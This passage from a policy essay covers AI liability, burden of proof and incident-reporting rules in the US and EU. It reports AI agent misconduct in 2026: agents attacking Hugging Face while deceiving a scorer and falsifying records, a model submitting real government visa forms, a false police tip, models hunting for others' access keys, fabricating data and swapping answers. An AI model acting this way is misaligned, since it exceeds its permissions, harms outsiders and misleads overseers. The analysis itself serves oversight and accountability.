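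Tesla said it could not find the detailed data that the car should have recorded. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. The data showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

McGee's fault was never in much doubt, since he had looked away from the road. Tesla also pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on that kind of road. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reported that the recovered data included a map flag marking the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. McGee could not have supplied that evidence even by describing his actions honestly.

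In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would owe about $172 million in total.

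The jury assigned the driver twice as much blame as the company but still punished the company. The percentages are the jury's judgment of how badly each party behaved, not a finding that Autopilot caused a third of the crash. If both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design were necessary for the crash, each was a but-for cause of all of it.

The plaintiffs were also lucky that the car that hit their family still contained a record of what it had done. Chatbot users have no similar record, so if OpenAI says it cannot find a safety flag, no outside expert can recover it from the user's phone.

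### Who should bear the doubt?

Cases like these suggest a fourth position, alongside blaming users, blaming the design and refusing to look for a single culprit. On this view, if the evidence cannot show who caused a harm, the party that held the records, or should have held them, ought to lose.

In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), a man had his appendix removed and woke up with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court required them to explain what had happened, even though they could not all have been at fault. Someone harmed by an AI system is in a similar position if everything that would explain the harm took place on the developer's servers.

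This goes further than an adverse inference, which mainly responds to misconduct. The company could lose the case even if its records went missing innocently. Supporters can argue that only the company could have kept the records, and that it will keep better ones if missing records cost it money.

The second argument matters more, because shifting the burden does not by itself make verdicts more accurate. Suppose there are 100 similar incidents with no surviving logs, and the design was at fault in 40 of them. If the victims have to prove their claims, they all lose, and 40 decisions are wrong. Requiring the developer to prove that the design was not at fault makes it lose every case, so 60 decisions are wrong. Shifting the burden is better only if it leads developers to keep logs that let courts tell when the design was at fault, or if we think it is much worse to leave a victim without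 compensation than to make an innocent company pay.

### Europe's new presumptions

The European Union has adopted a moderate version of this position. Its revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant still has to prove the harm and, normally, that a defect caused it, but the directive helps claimants in several situations.

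| What the claimant can show | What follows |
|---|---|
| Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate |
| The company failed to disclose that evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes a defect |
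| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm | The court presumes a defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The court presumes that the defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

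The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also ask the court to protect its trade secrets during disclosure, and can demand relevant evidence from the claimant.

The neighbour whose flat burned after a man lied to a chatbot about being a heating engineer could ask the court to order the developer to produce its tests of similar false claims, if she had the transcript and the fire report. If the developer had those tests and withheld them, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The man's lie could reduce his own compensation but not hers, because the directive does not let a company pay a victim less on the ground that a third party contributed to the harm.

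Her claim could still fail. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is like a mistake in a book. She would answer that the software produced the advice, and that the missing safeguard was the defect. European courts will have to decide when a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect in the software, and many claims about chatbots will depend on the answer.

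The directive has another gap where the fourth position depends on it most. The duty to disclose covers evidence that the company has at its disposal. A developer that never logged its chatbot's safety flags has no record of them to withhold, so a claimant may have to rely on the last row of the table and show that a defect was likely. A company with poor records could therefore be better off than one that kept good records and had to disclose them.

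The directive also allows claims only from individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data they did not use professionally. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim. Jason Lemkin's deleted database would probably not qualify either, since it held business records.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which can cover a wider range of harms, such as discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal. It formally withdrew it that October, leaving fault-based claims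 to each country's own law.

Each EU country has until 9 December 2026 to write the surviving directive, on product liability, into its own law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a country is late, a claimant there generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company. A model released before the deadline stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it substantially. Developers update their models so often that lawyers may spend a good deal of time arguing about which updates count as substantial.

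### Sealed evidence and blameless companies

Records obtained through a court may still be kept from the public. The published version of the motion against OpenAI redacts much of the testimony that the News Plaintiffs consider most damaging. A judge may read that testimony and reach a sound decision, but the public can't check the decision against it.

Settlements keep even more of the records from the public. In January 2026 Character.AI, a company that makes chatbots with invented personalities, and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits from families who said the chatbots had harmed their children. Settling may well have been wise for the families, but the public will probably never see most of the evidence a trial would have brought out. Because a company has the strongest reason to settle when its records look worst, the cases that reach a verdict are a poor guide to how often developers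 are at fault.

The objection to presumptions is that they can make a blameless company pay. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If the crash had destroyed the data, a court that presumed against the maker might have blamed Tesla for something the driver did. The design might still deserve scrutiny, as it did in Benavides, but Tesla would have lost its best evidence that the driver overrode Autopilot.

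A large developer can reduce this risk by keeping good logs, but that doesn't help a small company that releases a model for people to run on their own computers, because the company never sees the conversations. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that gives away a model to attract paying customers may not qualify. It would be fairer to hold missing records against a company only if it could reasonably have kept them. That would cover OpenAI's safety flags and its list of which model version was running on a given day, but not chat logs from a model running on a stranger's laptop.

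## What mandatory disclosure requires, and what it would need to require

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but usually only after somebody has been hurt, suspected the cause and sued. Disclosure laws could bring out some of the same evidence earlier, including in cases that never reach court. Most existing rules focus on when a developer must report an incident and are much less demanding about what evidence the report must include. Anyone judging whether a user or the design was at fault would need that evidence.

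### Six sets of rules

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would add federal rules. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July.

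| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Confidential, with yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 | None required |
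| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, mostly from December 2027 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market regulators | No duty to publish reports | The provider investigates and the regulator can follow up |
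| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Not public | None required, but the AI Office can demand information |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Like California's, but loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Confidential, with yearly anonymised reports to Congress | Regular outside audits |
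| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill | Attempts to evade control or gain unauthorised access, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days; sooner for imminent harm | Commerce Department, which tells congressional leaders | Exempt from public-records laws | Commerce can investigate compliance |

California law and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Illinois' SB 315 resembles New York's law and takes effect at the same time. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), federal law still did not clearly require companies to report an agent's escape at the end of November 2026.

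Older federal rules require companies to disclose some incidents for other reasons. A publicly traded company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident matters to investors. But Merken and Scarcella (2026) point out in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if no investors, consumers or private data are affected.

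The EU's reporting rules start at different times. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as hiring software. In 2026, the EU postponed its high-risk rules from August of that year to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models and already requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the detailed deadlines. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Article 55 duty since 2 August 2026.

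### The incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 failed its first big test. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but SB 53 requires a report of lost control only if it causes death or injury. The law's deception clause comes closer to covering the attack, since the agents were trying to fool a scorer and some had falsified parts of their own records. But the clause covers only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove and easy for a developer to deny.

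Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). But now it wants California to amend the law "to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

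OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the attack, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance is not binding.

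The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office questioned both companies about agents that had broken into other organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen spoke only of requests for information, though some news reports call this an investigation. These requests matter more than the reporting deadline because the office can ask for records that the developer left out. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

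Other cases did not fit the EU code's categories cleanly. The Next Web reached this conclusion about the DseWiki episode because agents that fill a dormant wiki with posts commit no obvious security breach and do no measurable harm. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI also filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

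Anthropic's visa form incident is a cleaner test of disclosure rules because no user attacked anything. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August 2026. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic reported the incident itself. SB 53 would not have required that report, since nobody was hurt. The AI Incident Reporting Act might have, but only if regulators treated submitting a public form as an attempt to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access.

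Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Anthropic would probably still have met a 15-day deadline, because such deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore has more time after an incident to report it.

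A report should give three dates: when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer told the people affected. Neither federal bill expressly includes all three in its list of what a report must contain. The FRONTIER Act lists the date of the incident, and the AI Incident Reporting Act lists the date of discovery, so a regulator might be unable to calculate the delay from a report made under either bill.

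The American laws are also poorly suited to the disputes in which developers most often blame users. A chatbot's contribution to one person's suicide is not a catastrophe under California's definition, and nobody would call it a loss of control. The EU's code does cover deaths that a model directly or indirectly led to. SB 243, California's separate law on companion chatbots, will require operators from July 2027 to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But, as in Raine, a count of referrals does not show what the chatbot wrote after making them.

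Many incidents also involve companies that trained no frontier model, and the DPD chatbot incident may be one of them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build on them. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A disclosure duty that falls only on developers would miss such a worm, because no developer would have logs of it.

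### Disclosure without a statute

After Anthropic disclosed the visa forms in October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but it had no reporting statute to support this demand. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing.

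Hoefer explains that those practices use the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent seriously breaches its operator's controls without being told to. The breach need not harm outsiders, so the visa forms seem to qualify. The definition also separates attacks from failures of the system itself. If an adversary directed the agent's actions, for example through hidden instructions on a web page, the definition does not treat the agent as the primary cause or the event as a control incident.

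This distinction is useful for explaining an incident but risky for deciding whether to report it. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page, follows some of its instructions, and then breaks into a system that the page never mentioned. The developer could blame the page and conclude that there was no control incident before anyone else had seen the logs. It would be safer to require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary, with the cause as one of the things the report must establish. The task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks, which may eventually close this gap in reporting.

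Companies have also made their own promises. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, 11 days after promising one in response to the wiki story. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for review and, if overruled, take it to senior leaders. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI promises to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

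Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track. This is understandable, since the other organisation may need time to repair its systems, but disclosure is therefore slowest when outsiders have been affected. The Hugging Face and DseWiki cases would probably both have gone on this track. OpenAI can issue an early notice in such cases but does not have to.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, models being trained separately exchanged answers through an internal software store. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in all six reports in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed some of the incidents late.

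Voluntary disclosure is better than none, and some of these cases would fall below every threshold now in force. But voluntary disclosure lets the company choose the timing. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

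### What a report would have to contain

The current rules do not require much. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. A company could meet these requirements by writing that a user bypassed its safeguards.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require more, including any "known or suspected threat actor, attack vector, system vulnerability, safeguard failure". The EU's code goes furthest, calling for a root-cause analysis that covers, as far as possible, the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. That would put the roles of the user and the design in one document, although the developer writes it.

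Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information that investigators of AI agent incidents may need, and mark whether each bears on the system, its context or the model's own errors. They mark users' prompts as evidence about context only. A developer that discloses only the prompts therefore discloses the evidence most likely to implicate the user. Records of changes to the system are evidence about its own faults, but outsiders rarely see them.

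The table below adapts their list to the question of blame. It adds failure rates, which they do not include.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompts and the replies | Whether anyone attacked, and how much effort it took | Redacted extracts in the report; full logs for investigators |
| The system prompt and any text the model looked up | Whether the instructions or a planted document caused the behaviour | Relevant parts in the report; full text for investigators |
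| Exact model version and settings | Which system to test | In the report |
| Change history | Whether an update came shortly before the failure | Summary in the report; details for investigators |
| Safety flags, and what happened after each | Whether the developer's systems noticed a problem and did nothing | In the report |
| Failure rates in ordinary and hostile use | Whether the attack was necessary | Counts and sampling method in the report |
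| Access to the version that failed | Whether removing one factor prevents the failure | Investigators only |

Suppose a customer goads a shop's chatbot for ten messages and it insults him. The developer's report includes the conversation, and readers would blame the customer. But the change history shows that the chatbot was updated the day before the insult, so investigators replay the conversation many times. The updated version insults him in 10% of runs, compared with 2% for the version before the update. When investigators remove the goading, the updated version insults him in only 0.1% of runs.

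The formula for the probability that a factor was necessary gives about (10 − 0.1) / 10 = 99% for the customer's goading and about (10 − 2) / 10 = 80% for the update, so most of the insults would not have happened without both. The conversation alone could have supported only the claim about the customer's goading.

Incident reports about agents also need information about the tools they used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of each tool's errors, its state before and after the agent used it, and how the agent got access. In the visa case, the model went looking for another form because the practice page failed to load, and it could submit one because it had an open connection to the internet.

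Investigators cannot examine the system involved in an incident if the developer has already changed or deleted it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sensibly requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A wider rule should still let developers stop ongoing harm by switching the model off or repairing it, provided that they first save a copy. Model-version attestation would let investigators confirm that the saved copy is the version that ran during the incident.

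### Checking the developer's account

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Governments should:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents in training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute agents
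5. specify which data developers must keep
6. try out legal protections for early and candid reports
7. require developers to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons with other companies.

After the incidents of 2026, mandatory disclosure must cover developers' internal use of models. Some earlier proposals would have missed the main incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, concerned models after deployment, but OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Better attribution would help people like DseWiki's maintainers learn whose agents had visited their site.

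The recommendation on independent investigation would make the most difference to arguments about blame. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent investigation agency alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Nobody has created one with the powers that aviation accident investigators have. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. An agency with a legal right to the records could have chosen its own dates and asked about training and safeguards.

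Such an agency would need people who can read millions of lines of agent logs, and developers are competing to hire the same people. Ezell and colleagues list this shortage of expertise among the obstacles. The agency could reasonably begin with a few serious cases a year.

A 2023 crash shows why somebody has to check a company's report. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision and pulled the taxi over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

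Cruise's early public account emphasised the human driver, who had fled, and how quickly the taxi had braked. Both points were accurate, but Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging, which the company's own design had caused. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. Employees had played the video to officials without explaining what it showed, and a bad connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it.

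The omission came out because regulators could compare Cruise's account with a video. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. The fines were small for a carmaker, and losing the permits did much more damage because the business could not run without them.

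AI developers generally don't need a permit to run a model, so disclosure laws have to rely on fines. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a company with billions in revenue might rather pay that than make a damaging disclosure. The two federal bills would allow fines of up to $1 million or $2 million for each day a violation continues, and the EU's fine of 3% of turnover is larger still. A fine for an incomplete report deters only if someone can find out what is missing, so the duty to keep logs matters as much as the size of the penalty.

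### Privacy, secrets and help to attackers

Fuller reports would contain things people told a chatbot in confidence. Ezell and colleagues propose redacting the report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who ask. Failure rates reveal even less personal data, since a developer can report that 3 of 30,000 sampled conversations went wrong without publishing any of them.

Even with redaction, there is still a tension over how long to keep the logs. The police tip went unnoticed for about two months, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine. Ezell and colleagues suggest a fairly short default, with longer storage where an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts. They would also limit which business customers can get agreements under which the developer stores nothing. This seems a fair compromise, but it means keeping more data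 about many people who did nothing wrong.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence, because developers can disclose information to regulators without disclosing it to competitors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could redact its published safety documents but would have to justify each redaction, keep the original for five years, and send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department. Developers also already publish some of the information said to be secret. Anthropic publishes many of its system prompts, and xAI began publishing Grok's after an incident.

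A detailed account of an attack can teach others to repeat it, and a developer may not be able to repair a model as quickly as ordinary software. Computer-security researchers have long handled this risk by telling the company first and publishing later, often after 90 days. An AI regulator could get the working prompt immediately, while the public gets a general description and a date for publishing the rest. Without that date, a company could describe any embarrassing fault as too dangerous to discuss. Withholding a prompt protects nobody once users are sharing it on Reddit, as they did with one that disrupted Copilot's responses.

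### Liability, and what aviation protects

Fear of lawsuits is a harder objection to answer. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers already knew. Those facts help prevent another incident, but a plaintiff needs them too, so a lawyer advising the company would want the report to be short.

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare one, as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting law itself. They could, however, act on it to prevent a danger, and a plaintiff could still win with evidence obtained independently.

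This protection is too broad if the aim is to learn who caused what. The original logs would stay available, because the company did not create them for the report. But suppose its engineers rerun the conversation without the user's trick, solely for the report, and the chatbot fails anyway. The injured person could not see that result, and might be unable to repeat the test without the old model.

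Aviation offers narrower protections. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, funds the system but leaves NASA to run it, because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them.

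A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime or an accident, and must be the pilot's first in five years. Serious accidents must be reported separately to the National Transportation Safety Board, so a confidential report about a near miss does not replace an investigation of a crash.

These protections cover individuals, whereas the AI Incident Reporting Act would protect companies, so the FAA's programme for airlines is a closer comparison. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the regulator finds out, stops it at once, and makes a lasting fix. An AI version could waive fines for prompt and complete reports, and withdraw the waiver if later evidence shows that the developer left out something important, as Cruise did. It could also follow American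 practice on air accidents and keep investigators' conclusions out of damages suits while leaving the facts available, including the results of any reruns.

Employees need protection too. An engineer who notices that an agent has left its test environment may know about it weeks before the company decides how to classify the incident. OpenAI's framework lets staff appeal to senior leaders, but those leaders work for the company that disclosure would harm. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department. The department would have to review developers' reports, but would not have to review the public's.

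### Too many reports

If every odd reply counts as an incident, regulators will receive more reports than they can handle and may miss the serious cases. The AI Incident Reporting Act risks this because it covers any behaviour in which a model appears to deceive its evaluators or get round safeguards, except for some behaviour that a test deliberately provoked. If one in 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned after its break-ins contained such behaviour, that scan alone would have produced about 4,800 reports.

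A high reporting threshold limits the number of reports but excludes near misses, which are often the only warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other industries, counts near misses as incidents and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a good test, under which a near miss matters if serious harm was likely and only luck, not the developer's safeguards, prevented it. For example, if a model submits 20 visa applications and the government happens to process none of them, the developer's controls did little to prevent harm.

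Most of the rest could be reported as regular totals. American regulators already let medical device makers report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries. A developer could report each serious case separately and, every three months, publish how many minor failures of each kind it found, how many conversations it checked, and how many of the failures followed an attack. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes how to sort through incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. Regular totals would make that sorting easier and supply the failure rates in ordinary use that outsiders have lacked since Tay.
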